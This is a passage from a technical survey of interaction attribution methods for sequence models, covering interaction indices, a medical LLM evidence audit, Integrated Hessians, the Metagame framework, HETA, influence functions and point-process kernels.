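For the pair AB, the example gives 2 with Möbius coefficients, 3 with Shapley–Taylor, and 3.5 with the Shapley interaction index, the Banzhaf interaction index and order-2 Faith-Shap. The five methods differ only in how much of the three-way term, m(ABC) = 3, they add to m(AB) = 2. Möbius coefficients add none of it, Shapley–Taylor adds a third, and the other three add half.

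The same is true in longer sequences. Every index here equals the pair's own Möbius coefficient plus a fraction of the coefficient of each larger set that contains the pair. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, list these fractions for the Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices, and the formulas above give the rest:

| Events in the larger set | Möbius | Shapley interaction | Banzhaf interaction | Shapley–Taylor (order 2) | Faith-Shap (order 2) |
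|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 3/10 |
| 10 | 0 | 1/9 | 1/256 | 1/45 | 3/55 |

The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices agree on three-way terms but differ on terms of four or more events. Suppose a fourth event D adds 12 to the output, but only when A, B and C are all present. The pair AB then scores 7.5 on the Shapley interaction index, 6.5 on the Banzhaf interaction index, 7.1 on Faith-Shap and 5 on Shapley–Taylor, while its Möbius coefficient stays at 2. If a model has no terms larger than pairs, all five indices agree.

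Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap scores also depend on the order of explanation. If the analyst scores triples as well as pairs in the three-event example, the three-way term gets its own score and AB's score falls to 2 on both indices, although neither the model nor the input has changed. The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices for AB stay at 3.5. A published Shapley–Taylor or Faith-Shap score is therefore hard to interpret without its order.

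The biggest practical difference between the indices may be which masked inputs they rely on. For a pair in a sequence with 100 other events, Möbius coefficients put all their weight on contexts where at least 75 of those events are missing, since they use only the empty context. Shapley–Taylor puts 45% of its weight on such contexts, the Shapley interaction index 26%, Faith-Shap 17% and the Banzhaf interaction index almost none. Nearly all of the Banzhaf index's contexts keep about half the events, so it also almost never tests the pair in a nearly complete sequence. If a model behaves erratically on heavily masked input, Möbius and Shapley–Taylor scores are the most likely to be unreliable.

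The second difference with every other event in place, which is 5 for AB, is a separate measure from these indices. It needs only four model runs and has a simple interpretation for the prediction the model actually made. Computing the indices exactly takes up to 2ⁿ runs, so long sequences require sampling, Fourier or surrogate estimators. However, the indices include information about how the pair behaves when the rest of the sequence is different.

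### An audit of medical language models

Exact computation is possible when there are only a few events. Liao, Deng and Ren used Möbius coefficients to study how language models combine clinical findings in *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (2026). They tested four medical models and one general-purpose model, all open-weight with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Each event was a unit of evidence, such as a symptom, a risk factor or an explicitly absent finding like "no recent travel". They selected eight units in each of 500 cases from DDXPlus, a dataset of structured patient records, and six in each of 200 cases from CupCase and MedCase, two collections of written case reports.

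Liao and colleagues ran a model on all 256 subsets of the eight selected units. Each prompt left out the selected units that were not in the subset, and the model chose from a list of lettered diagnoses. In DDXPlus, every prompt also included the patient's unselected findings. The value function was the log-probability of the letter for the diagnosis under study minus that of its strongest competitor, so it was positive when the model ranked that diagnosis first. Liao and colleagues then computed Möbius coefficients for single units, pairs and triples, and kept those with an absolute value of at least 0.5.

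Automatic rules sorted the coefficients by sign and by each finding's clinical role, such as whether it supports the diagnosis or a competing one. Conflict, cancellation or redundancy between findings made up 47.1% of the total strength (the sum of the coefficients' absolute values) in DDXPlus, 45.8% in CupCase and 52.2% in MedCase. Most of the rest was plausible support for the diagnosis. Absent findings that increased support for a diagnosis, a suspicious category, accounted for only 2.2% in DDXPlus.

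A negative interaction can therefore reflect sound reasoning. Evidence for pneumonia should make asthma less likely, and two findings that indicate the same thing shouldn't count twice. To check the labels, five medical reviewers examined 130 strong interactions from DDXPlus without knowing which model or category they came from. All five agreed on 77% of the items before discussion, and they finally judged 111 interactions valid, 8 questionable and 11 invalid. None of the 40 conflicts was invalid, and all 11 invalid interactions were among the 20 items in which an absent finding appeared to increase support. In some of the invalid interactions, "no recent travel" combined with other findings to favour allergic sinusitis or Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder. In others, the answer to whether a skin lesion peels affected the score for an inguinal hernia.

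Scoring only single units, which takes 9 subsets per case, would have found none of the 11. Scoring single units and pairs, which takes 37 subsets, would have found 4. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that this somewhat overstates the case for triples, because they drew the 11 from an analysis that already included triples. Triples also made up 59.5% of the strong coefficients in DDXPlus, with pairs at 26.2% and single units at 14.3%. But eight units form 56 triples, 28 pairs and 8 singles, so triples are 61% of all coefficients, strong or not. A triple's coefficient also combines eight model outputs, while a pair's combines four, so small irregularities can more easily add up to 0.5.

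Some of the interactions may come from how the margin is defined. Suppose three diagnoses start with equal scores. One finding raises the first competitor's score by 3, another raises the second competitor's score by 3, and neither has any other effect. The margin of the remaining diagnosis is 0 with neither finding, −3 with either one, and still −3 with both, because only the strongest competitor counts. The second difference is −3 + 3 + 3 + 0 = +3, even though the model only adds up evidence for each diagnosis. The strict screening rules in the audit flag positive interactions between findings that support only competitors, so they could flag this harmless case.

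The baseline also affected the results. In the main experiments, Liao and colleagues deleted hidden units from the prompt. On 200 DDXPlus cases, they instead kept each hidden field and marked it "not specified". The number of suspicious interactions per case fell only from 2.38 to 2.17 for the general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but from 1.38 to 0.15 for BioMistral-7B, so nearly nine in ten of BioMistral-7B's suspicious interactions depended on deletion. Choosing a different set of eight units changed about half of the top interactions, but the overall shares of conflict and support stayed similar.

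Liao and colleagues also checked whether suspicious findings affected the full prediction. In one hernia case, removing the skin findings raised the margin for hernia by 2.25 and left its rank the same, so the model was evidently not relying on the rash to diagnose a hernia. In a larger test on 86 records, removing or rewriting skin findings strongly changed the prediction in 29.3% of the hernia trials with high skin effects and in 27.8% of the trials in a low-effect control group, which had only five records. The groups differed more clearly in the strongest competitor's score, which the edit lowered in 44.3% of the hernia trials and in none of the control trials. This suggests that the skin findings mainly supported rival diagnoses.

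Möbius coefficients measure the joint effect of a few findings when the other selected units are hidden, but a doctor would normally give the model the whole case. Liao and colleagues had already run the models on all 256 subsets, so they could have computed the Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices, or the second differences in the complete case, without any further runs. That comparison would have shown which of the suspicious combinations still matter when the model has all the evidence.

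## Second derivatives and changes in attribution

Computing interaction indices requires running the model on many masked copies of an input. If the model is a neural network, an analyst can also use its derivatives. A backward pass, the routine used to train the network, gives the derivative of the output with respect to every input number at once and takes about as much compute as a few ordinary runs. Methods that use derivatives can therefore score many pairs quickly, but their scores differ from second differences in ways that affect how to interpret them.

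### The mixed second derivative

Most sequence models turn each event into numbers, so an analyst can change an event slightly instead of removing it. Suppose for simplicity that a single number, xᵢ, represents event i, and let f(x) be the model's output. If the analyst changes xᵢ by h and xⱼ by k, the second difference of the four outputs, divided by hk, approaches the mixed second derivative ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ as h and k shrink to zero. This derivative measures how fast the output's slope in xᵢ changes as xⱼ changes. The Hessian is the table of second derivatives for all pairs.

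Integrating the mixed derivative over the rectangle between the baseline and actual values of xᵢ and xⱼ gives the ordinary second difference. But the actual input is only one corner of that rectangle, and the derivative there can be very different from its values elsewhere in the rectangle.

For example, suppose a model applies the S-shaped logistic function to 20(x₁ + x₂) − 30, where each event is 1 when present and 0 when absent. The output is almost exactly 1 with both events and almost exactly 0 otherwise, so the second difference is 1.00. But with both events present, the curve has flattened out, and the mixed derivative is only −0.018, which also has the wrong sign. This flattening is called saturation, and confident predictions are especially prone to it. Janizek and colleagues found it in their XOR network, where the Hessian was zero at every real input.

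ReLU networks pose a more basic problem for methods that use the Hessian. The function ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is also 1 when both events are present and 0 otherwise. Its graph consists of two planes that meet in a crease. The second derivatives are zero on the planes and don't exist on the crease, so these methods find no interaction between the two events, even though their second difference is 1. The graph of a larger network built only from ReLUs and weighted sums has many more flat pieces, but its second derivatives are still zero or undefined.

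In a yes/no classifier of this kind, differentiating the probability instead of the log-odds gives non-zero second derivatives, but they come entirely from the change of scale. Transformers are better suited to second derivatives because attention multiplies quantities from different events.

### Integrated Hessians

Saturation also affects ordinary gradients, which is why Integrated Gradients averages them along the path from the baselines, x′, to the actual values, x:

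φᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

The attribution φᵢ is itself a function of the input with its own derivatives. Janizek and colleagues therefore apply Integrated Gradients a second time, to φᵢ, and ask how much event j contributes to the attribution of event i. For two different events, the resulting Integrated Hessians score is

Γᵢⱼ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ ∂²f(x′ + αβ(x − x′))/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα dβ.

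Here α runs along the path of the first attribution and β along the path of the second. The factor α comes from the chain rule, and the factor β appears because the second path scales xᵢ − x′ᵢ by β. The score for a pair does not depend on which event is attributed first, so Γᵢⱼ = Γⱼᵢ.

Only the product αβ determines where the formula evaluates the derivative, so the double integral reduces to a single weighted integral along a straight path. At a fraction u of the way from the baseline to the input, the weight is −u ln u. The weight is largest at about 37% of the way and zero at both ends, so the saturated endpoint gets no weight. For text, however, the method relies on inputs where every word is partway between its baseline and its real embedding, and these inputs don't correspond to any actual sentence.

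An event also has a self-interaction term, Γᵢᵢ, which contains first derivatives as well:

Γᵢᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ dα dβ + (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ ∂²f/∂xᵢ² dα dβ,

with both derivatives taken at x′ + αβ(x − x′). (The journal version of the paper misprints the second derivative as a mixed one. Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025), in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, give it correctly.)

The scores satisfy completeness at two levels. An event's self-term and its interactions with all other events add up to its attribution φᵢ, because every attribution is zero at the baseline. The attributions in turn add up to f(x) − f(x′). Each pair appears in the table twice, as Γᵢⱼ and Γⱼᵢ, so its share of the prediction is 2Γᵢⱼ.

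The analyst approximates the integrals with a sum over a grid of values for α and β. If there is no natural baseline, a variant called Expected Hessians draws baselines from the training data and averages over them. A word's embedding may have hundreds of numbers, so two words have a block of scores, one for each pairing of their numbers. Adding up the block gives one score for the pair of words and preserves completeness.

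The earlier comparison of DistilBERT and a convolutional network on "this movie was not bad" used these scores. The two models' interactions differed greatly in size as well as in sign. Janizek and colleagues plotted DistilBERT's scores on a scale that runs to 0.4 and the convolutional network's on one that runs to 0.0015. Perhaps the convolutional network mostly added up the effects of individual words, but the sizes are comparable only if the two models' outputs have similar scales. On the validation reviews, DistilBERT was 91% accurate and the convolutional network 82%.

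In another review, DistilBERT had a positive interaction between "painfully" and "funny", although "painfully" had a negative attribution. In a third review, several negative adjectives interacted positively with one another, showing the same redundancy as in "bad, awful".

Janizek and colleagues also timed Integrated Hessians against other methods on a small network with five layers of 128 units, computing all pairwise interactions for 1,000 inputs. It was slower than the alternatives with few features but among the fastest with 500. At 500 features, a sampling estimate of the Shapley interaction index did not finish and would have taken about 1,000 hours. The alternatives need at least one run per pair, whereas a graphics processor can compute the entries of a Hessian in parallel.

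That advantage is harder to get with text. A passage of 500 words with 768 numbers each has 384,000 input numbers, so the full Hessian has about 147 billion entries. A Hessian–vector product multiplies the Hessian by a chosen vector without building the full matrix, and takes about as much compute as two backward passes. One product gives a word's interactions with every other word at one point on the path if the vector contains only that word's difference from its baseline.

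Butler and colleagues treat attribution as an operation on functions, so it can be repeated to score larger groups, such as three times for triples. They fitted a statistical model called a Gaussian process to 500 noisy samples of a known formula containing terms such as 3x₁x₂x₃ and x₅x₆. The second-order scores showed the right pairs. However, they compared their results with the scores for the true formula, not with the size of its interaction terms. The test therefore shows that the method can recover these scores from data, but not how well the scores measure interactions.

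### Smoothing a ReLU network

To apply Integrated Hessians to a ReLU network, Janizek and colleagues replace each ReLU with a rounded version called SoftPlus:

SoftPlus(x) = (1/b) log(1 + exp(bx)).

The larger b is, the sharper the bend. The network needs no retraining, and Janizek and colleagues cite a proof that the replacement barely changes its outputs or first-order attributions. This can't hold for every b, since the replacement's output at x = 0 is 0.07 when b = 10 and 0.69 when b = 1, instead of 0. A very large b squeezes the curvature into a narrow spike that the grid can miss. Janizek and colleagues prove for a one-layer network that the number of grid points needed grows at most with the square of b.

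*SmoothHess* (Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, 2023) smooths the network's output instead of its individual units. It adds Gaussian noise to the input, averages the outputs, and takes the Hessian of that average. The network's Hessians at the noisy inputs are all zero, so the method estimates the smoothed Hessian from gradients instead, using an extension of Stein's lemma. For noise with variance σ² in every direction, the estimate is the average of δᵢ × ∂f/∂xⱼ, divided by σ², where δᵢ is the noise in xᵢ. The score is positive if raising xᵢ tends to raise the slope in xⱼ.

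This lets the analyst directly control the size of the neighbourhood the score describes. Torop and colleagues trained a ReLU network on a function equal to 5x₁x₂, 3x₁x₂, 12x₁x₂ or −10x₁x₂, depending on the quadrant. At the point where the quadrants meet, SmoothHess gave about 2.5, the average of the four coefficients, at every noise level except the smallest. The SoftPlus version gave that value only over a narrow range of b. On three image datasets, SmoothHess combined with smoothed gradients also predicted nearby outputs more accurately than the SoftPlus version in all 18 comparisons.

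In one example with sequence data, a convolutional network predicted the volume of air a patient exhaled in the first second from a curve of the air breathed out over time. The curves came from tests that clinicians had rejected because of coughing. In a patient with an early cough, the first half-second interacted most strongly with the flat stretch that the cough had caused. In a patient without an early cough, the strongest interactions came later and were smaller. The result is medically plausible, though two curves are only an illustration.

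SmoothHess still describes the model's behavior near the actual input, not the change from the baseline. For ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) with both events present, it gives an interaction of nearly zero when the noise has σ = 0.1, and 0.21 when σ = 0.5. An analyst who wants to know what happens when events are missing needs noise wide enough to reach inputs without those events, or a different method.

### Interaction that ends up in the self-terms

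Integrated Hessians with a sharp SoftPlus detects only part of the interaction in ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). Each of the two pair entries is 0.17, for a total of 0.35. The remaining 0.65 is in the self-terms, even though neither event has any effect without the other.

*The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* illustrates this leakage with a simple formula. Let f = x₁ + I, where I = x₁x₂² and both baselines are zero. The term x₁ is a main effect, and I is purely an interaction because it is zero if either event is absent. Integrated Gradients gives x₁ + I/3 to the first event and 2I/3 to the second, which gets the larger share of I because x₂ is squared.

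Integrated Hessians then divides each attribution again in the same proportions, one third to the first event and two thirds to the second, because each attribution is still a multiple of x₁x₂². The second event's 2I/3 splits into 2I/9 for the pair and 4I/9 for its self-term. The first event's I/3 splits into 2I/9 for the pair and I/9 for its self-term. The two pair entries add up to 4I/9, and the two self-terms add up to 5I/9.

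A non-zero self-term is not evidence that an event has a main effect. Here x₂ does nothing on its own, but its self-term is 4I/9, as much as both pair entries combined. This undermines a common reading of the self-term, which Janizek and colleagues describe as an event's main effect after subtracting all interactions. The self-term does equal the event's full attribution when the event has no interactions.

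A fixed correction can't repair the scores either, because the pair's share of a term depends on the exponents. For a term x₁ᵖx₂^q, the share is 2pq/(p + q)², which is one half when p and q are equal, 4/9 in this example, and 17% for x₁x₂¹⁰. Two interactions of equal size can therefore get very different scores. But leakage doesn't create interactions in a model that only adds up separate effects, since the mixed derivatives are then zero. Integrated Hessians is thus more trustworthy for detecting interacting pairs than for measuring how much of a prediction they explain.

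### Mutating one position and attributing again

Integrated Hessians measures how one event affects another's attribution. A more direct way to measure this is to compute the attributions, change event j, recompute them, and see how event i's attribution changed.

Greenside, Shimko and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering epistatic feature interactions from neural network models of regulatory DNA sequences*, do this for models of DNA. Their method, Deep Feature Interaction Maps, works as follows:

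1. Compute an attribution for every nucleotide in the sequence with one backward pass.
2. Mutate one nucleotide, the source, and leave the rest alone.
3. Compute all the attributions again.
4. Subtract each nucleotide's new attribution from its old one. The difference is the source's interaction score with that nucleotide, the target.
5. Repeat for the other possible mutations of the source and keep the largest score for each target.
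6. Repeat for every source position and arrange the scores in a map.

A positive score means the target contributed more before the mutation. The method can also treat a motif, a short DNA pattern that a protein recognises, as one event. It then replaces the source motif with average background frequencies of the four nucleotides and sums the attributions across the target motif.

The method's main advantage is that it takes less computation. For a sequence of 1,000 nucleotides, covering all single mutations takes about 3,000 backward passes, while testing every double mutation takes about 4.5 million runs of the model. The method also works on ReLU networks, because a mutation is a full-sized step that can switch units on or off and so change the gradients.

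If an attribution is the drop in output when the analyst removes the target, the interaction score is the second difference with the rest of the sequence in place. Greenside and colleagues instead used gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference sequence. With these attributions, mutating i and measuring the change in j's attribution can give a different score from mutating j and measuring the change in i's.

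A simulated test of the method used 60,000 random sequences of 200 nucleotides. A third contained the motif for the protein ELF1, a third the motif for SIX5, and a third both. Some also contained motifs for AP1 or TAL1 as decoys. A convolutional network learned to identify the sequences with both ELF1 and SIX5, reaching 100% accuracy on validation data. Of all the motif pairs, only ELF1 with SIX5 had high scores, and most of these remained significant after correction for multiple tests. This was an easy case because the network had learned a clear-cut rule perfectly, but the decoys show that the method does not flag motifs merely for being present.

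The tests on real data are harder to score because nobody knows all the true interactions. Greenside and colleagues trained a network to recognise where the proteins GATA1, GATA2 and TAL1 bind in blood-related cells. GATA1 and TAL1 are known to bind together, and their motifs interacted more strongly within 20 nucleotides of each other than at any greater distance. A few strong interactions spanned about 70 nucleotides. Separate work on genetic variants had found that changes to a GATA1 motif could affect TAL1 binding up to 75 nucleotides away.

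A second network predicted which stretches of DNA are accessible to proteins. For five proteins, Greenside and colleagues compared genetic variants known to alter binding with control variants that do not. The variants that alter binding had larger interaction scores with nearby nucleotides for all five proteins. Some lay just outside a weak motif, and changing them removed the importance assigned to the motif's core. This supports the model's biological relevance, though a variant with a large effect of its own may also change more of the surrounding attributions.

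The third network, trained on laboratory measurements, predicted how tightly the yeast protein Cbf1 binds to a fixed core with five variable nucleotides on either side. Across the 5,000 strongest-binding sequences, a T just before the core interacted strongly with an A just after it. An earlier study had found the same interaction by fitting a simpler model with explicit pair terms to the network's outputs. Agreement between two such different methods is good evidence that the network uses this interaction.

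Greenside and colleagues recommend using the maps only for correctly predicted examples. That makes sense for learning about biology, but someone debugging a model will often want the interactions behind its mistakes. They also warn that any fault in the underlying attribution method will affect the maps, and suggest using more than one method.

### Sum of Powers and the Metagame

Deep Feature Interaction Maps changes each source while all the other events are present, so it shares a limitation with a second difference from a single context. Daniel Lundstrom and Meisam Razaviyayn addressed both this limitation and leakage with their Sum of Powers method. As *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* describes it, the method keeps event i at its actual value and computes its Integrated Gradients attribution with different subsets of the other events present. It then finds the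 Shapley value of each other event's effect on that attribution.

The Metagame extends this idea to any attribution method that can run on masked inputs. Let φᵢ(S) be the attribution of event i when only the events in S are present. For each target i, the framework sets up a game in which the players are all the other events, and the value of a group S is

νᵢ(S) = φᵢ(S ∪ {i}).

The directional score from j to i is the Shapley value of j in this game:

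φⱼ→ᵢ = Σ [φᵢ(S ∪ {i, j}) − φᵢ(S ∪ {i})] / [(n − 1) C(n − 2, s)],

where S runs over all sets that contain neither event, s is the size of S, and n is the number of events in the sequence. The event's own effect, φᵢ→ᵢ, is its attribution with every other event replaced by its baseline. This own effect and the scores from all other events add up to φᵢ.

In the three-event example used for the interaction indices, A contributes 1 alone, A and B together add 2, and all three events add another 3. The Shapley value of A is 1 when A is alone, 2 with B, 1 with C, and 3 with both. B raises it by 1 without C and by 2 with C, so B's score is the average, 1.5. C raises it by 0 without B and by 1 with B, so C's score is 0.5. A's attribution of 3 consists of 1 of its own, 1.5 from B and 0.5 from C. Measuring each change only in the full sequence, as Deep Feature Interaction Maps does, would give 2 for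 B and 1 for C. Together with A's own 1, these add up to 4 instead of 3, because both scores include A's share of the three-way term.

A's score for its effect on B is also 1.5, and the scores in the two directions add up to 3, the pair's Shapley–Taylor index. The two scores add up to this index in general when the underlying attributions are Shapley values. When the underlying attributions are Integrated Gradients attributions, the two scores add up to the pair's Sum of Powers score.

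Leakage disappears because the target never varies. With x₂ at its baseline, f = x₁ + I reduces to x₁, so the first event's own effect is exactly x₁. With x₁ at its baseline, f is zero, so the second event has no effect of its own. Everything else goes to the pair:

| Method | Own effect of 1 | Own effect of 2 | From 2 to 1 | From 1 to 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | x₁ + I/9 | 4I/9 | 2I/9 | 2I/9 | x₁ + I |
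| Shapley value applied twice | x₁ + I/4 | I/4 | I/4 | I/4 | x₁ + I |
| Metagame with Integrated Gradients | x₁ | 0 | I/3 | 2I/3 | x₁ + I |
| Metagame with Shapley values | x₁ | 0 | I/2 | I/2 | x₁ + I |
| Metagame with gradient × input | x₁ | 0 | I | 2I | x₁ + 3I |

The last row shows that the Metagame does not correct a faulty attribution method. Multiplying each input by its gradient gives attributions that add up to more than the prediction, and the Metagame divides up the excess along with the rest.

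The word "directional" can mislead here. With Shapley values, the effect of x₁ on the attribution of x₂ always equals the reverse effect, so comparing them gives no information about direction. With Integrated Gradients, the first effect is twice the second only because the formula squares x₂. Neither version shows which event came first or measures one event's influence on the model's prediction of the other.

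*The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* includes a test where the right answer is known. The model is a 760-parameter transformer that adds and subtracts integers from −9 to 9, with a mask token that stands for an average over possible tokens. A minus sign should have no effect when the next number is hidden, because that number is as likely to be positive as negative. Integrated Hessians nevertheless gave the sign a self-term, while the Metagame with Shapley values correctly gave it almost none.

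The results were less clear when the Metagame used AttnLRP, a method that passes a prediction backwards through a transformer's layers to its input tokens. In an example that subtracts −5, the minus sign raised the attribution of "−5" by 5.38, but "−5" lowered the attribution of the minus sign by 1.95. Their joint effect in arithmetic is +5, so the opposite directions of these changes reflect how AttnLRP divides credit more than how subtraction works.

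The same combination produced the scores for Gemma 3. For the vegan recipe prompt, it highlighted two pairs of neighbouring words, "is" with "vegan" and "honey" with "butter". Neither is the decisive pair, "vegan" with "honey butter". The paper calls its language-model analysis a qualitative showcase of a few prompts and acknowledges that a proper comparison needs tests of faithfulness.

Metagame has stronger evidence from models that match text with images. In a test with four pictures in a grid, the method had to connect each object's name to the right picture. Attention maps alone scored 0.25, the same as chance, and the Metagame version scored 0.90 for CLIP. The task requires pair scores because a single map of important image regions cannot show which word goes with which region.

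The framework takes a lot of computation for long texts because every subset of events needs its own attribution run. The paper recommends exact computation only for fewer than 20 players and sampling for more.

### Second-order attribution in large language models

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, use second derivatives to explain how language models with up to 70 billion parameters choose the next token. Their score for an input token combines three quantities:

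score = attention flow × (β × curvature + γ × information loss).

Attention flow measures how much the token can affect the target through the model's attention layers. Information loss is the change in the model's predicted probabilities when the researchers mask the token. Curvature comes from the Hessian of the target's log-probability. The weights β and γ are both 0.5 in the main experiments.

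To estimate a token's curvature, HETA fills that token's part of a vector with random values of +1 and −1, multiplies the vector by the Hessian, and adds up the absolute values in the same part of the result. Pramanik and colleagues say that this term captures interactions, but it uses only second derivatives within a single token's embedding and omits those that involve two different tokens. If the output were x₁x₂, the curvature term would be zero for both tokens, even though the output consists entirely of their interaction. HETA therefore scores single tokens and does not measure interactions between pairs.

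HETA did well in the paper's own tests. In one, the researchers perturbed tokens according to their attribution scores and measured how much the output changed. On a dataset of long-range word relationships, HETA scored 10.3 for the model GPT-J, compared with at most 2.05 for nine other methods. Removing any of HETA's three components made the results worse, so curvature appears to help.

Another test puts an irrelevant story before a passage that answers a question, and subtracts the attribution on the story from the attribution on the answer's evidence. HETA scored 4.80, and the next best method scored 3.60. The paper says the attributions sum to one, but then a non-negative method like HETA could not score above 1, so the published numbers must be on some other scale.

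Second derivatives require a lot of computation in models of this size. The default version of HETA approximates the Hessian and divides long inputs into overlapping windows of 512 tokens. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, Pramanik and colleagues computed curvature in only the last six layers.

Extending the exact version of HETA to pairs might take little extra computation. Each Hessian–vector product returns values for every token, but HETA keeps only those for the token it started from and discards the rest, which contain the mixed derivatives with all the other tokens. These derivatives would describe the model only near the actual input, so they would miss interactions that saturation hides.

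## Influence functions

Integrated Hessians differentiates a prediction with respect to the numbers that represent each event. A related statistical tool, the influence function, differentiates an estimate with respect to the weight of a whole observation to describe how a training example affects a fitted model. Researchers who model events in continuous time use the same name for a curve that gives the effect of a past event on the later rate of another type of event. This curve describes influence rather than interaction because it has one source and one target.

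### Changing the weight of an observation

Suppose four readings are 1, 1, 5 and 5, and the estimate is their mean, 3. Each reading starts with a weight of 1. If an analyst slightly raises the weight of a reading x, the weighted mean changes at a rate of (x − 3)/4, which is 0.5 for a reading of 5. Frank Hampel, who developed influence functions around 1970, defined them for any rule T that turns a distribution F of data into an estimate:

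IF(z) = d/dε T((1 − ε)F + εδ_z), evaluated at ε = 0.

Here δ_z is the distribution with all its weight on z. For the mean, IF(z) is z minus the mean, which is 2 for a reading of 5. Dividing this by the number of readings gives the 0.5 above. IF(z) grows without limit as z grows, so a single extreme reading can move the mean by any amount. The median's influence function has an upper limit, so bad data affects the median less.

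A trained model is an estimate too. Its parameters minimise the average loss, a measure of error, over n training examples. If example z gets an extra weight ε, the parameters θ change at the rate

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z),

where ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z and H is the Hessian of the average loss. This Hessian holds derivatives with respect to the model's parameters, whereas Integrated Hessians uses derivatives with respect to its inputs. Multiplying by the gradient of a prediction f gives the effect on that prediction, −∇fᵀH⁻¹∇L(z). Setting ε to −1/n then estimates how the prediction would change if z had not been in the training set.

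Koh and Liang (2017) brought this formula to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, using Hessian–vector products to avoid building H. They used the method to trace predictions to the training examples that influenced them and to find mislabelled examples.

The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum where H is invertible, which is rarely true of deep networks. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2021), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, found that the estimates were often inaccurate for deep networks. Bae and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, attributed much of the error to comparing the estimates with the results of retraining from scratch, which the usual calculation predicts poorly for neural networks. It better approximates the effect of adjusting the existing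 network while keeping its parameters and outputs close to what they were. Grosse and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, scaled an approximation to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. At that size, the method is more useful for finding training passages relevant to an answer than for predicting the effect of retraining.

### Pairs and groups of training examples

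First-order influences add up across a group, so they cannot show an interaction. In the example with four readings, their sum predicts that removing both 5s will lower the mean by 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, but the mean falls by 2, from 3 to 1. Removing a single 5 lowers it to 2.33, so the second difference is 3 − 2.33 − 2.33 + 1 = −0.67. It is negative because each 5 raises the mean by less when the other is present.

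Second derivatives capture part of this. The mixed derivative of the mean with respect to the weights of the two 5s is −0.25, and so is the second derivative with respect to each weight. Including these terms gives a predicted fall of 1.5, halfway between the first-order estimate and the actual fall.

For a trained model, let g_a and H_a be the gradient and Hessian of the loss on example a, and likewise for b. Differentiating the condition for a minimum twice gives

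∂²θ/∂ε_a∂ε_b = H⁻¹(H_a H⁻¹g_b + H_b H⁻¹g_a) + a term in third derivatives of the loss.

The bracket means that example a changes the curvature of the training loss, and this curvature determines how far example b can move the parameters. The third-derivative term is zero for a linear model with squared-error loss.

Basu, You and Feizi (2020) derived second-order terms of this kind for whole groups in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*. In linear models, these terms brought the estimates closer to the results of retraining, across groups of different sizes and types. Analysts who only want to rank groups may not need them, because Koh and colleagues (2019) found in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* that first-order sums often correlated well with the actual effects even when their magnitudes were badly wrong.

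For a model trained on medical records, each of these terms describes two patients in the training set, not two events in the record of the patient whose prediction needs explaining.

### Giving weights to input events

The same construction works for input events if each event gets a weight that moves it between its baseline x′ᵢ and its actual value xᵢ:

xᵢ(w) = x′ᵢ + wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ).

A weight of 1 leaves the event as it is, and a weight of 0 replaces it with its baseline. Let g(w) be the model's output for a given set of weights. When a single number represents each event, the mixed second derivative is

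∂²g/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ.

With embeddings, the analyst sums these products, as in Integrated Hessians. The model's parameters stay fixed, so the formula needs no H⁻¹ and no assumption about training.

As before, integrating the mixed derivative gives the second difference. The derivative's value at the actual input only approximates that difference, and saturation can make the approximation inaccurate. The approximation is exact if the output is a sum of terms that each depend on at most one of the two weights, plus a constant multiple of their product.

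The approximation is riskier for input events than for training examples. Removing one record from a training set of a million reduces that record's weight in the average loss from one millionth to zero, and a derivative approximates the effect of such a small change well. Removing a word from a sentence changes the model's input much more.

Published work already computes this derivative for input events under another name. Integrated Hessians adds up the derivative along the path from the baselines to the actual input, which is more reliable than applying the statistical formula directly to input events.

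### Kernels in point-process models

A temporal point process is a probabilistic model of when events occur. Liguori, Minici and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling Events and Interactions through Temporal Processes*, define its conditional intensity as the expected rate of events at time t, given the history up to t:

λ(t) = lim E[number of events between t and t + Δt | history] / Δt, as Δt shrinks to zero.

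With several event types, each type k has its own intensity λₖ(t). In a Hawkes process, named after the statistician Alan Hawkes, it has the form

λₖ(t) = μₖ + Σ φₖ,ₖᵢ(t − tᵢ), summed over all past events i.

Here μₖ is the rate at which type k occurs spontaneously, kᵢ is the type of past event i, and tᵢ is its time. The function φ is the influence function in the point-process sense, also called a kernel. A common choice is φ(s) = αβ exp(−βs), which jumps when the past event occurs and then decays at rate β. The area under this curve is α, the expected number of type-k events that each such event triggers directly.

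Removing event A from the history lowers the rate by A's own kernel value, whether or not B is present. The second difference on the rate is therefore zero for every pair of past events, in every context. Deletion is a clean baseline here because each kernel depends on the time since its event and not on the event's place in the sequence. (The kernel covers only direct effects, since any later events that A triggered stay in the history.)

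In a log-linear model, effects add up in the logarithm of the rate, so they multiply in the rate itself. The table compares the two models when they agree on the rate with no past events, with A alone and with B alone:

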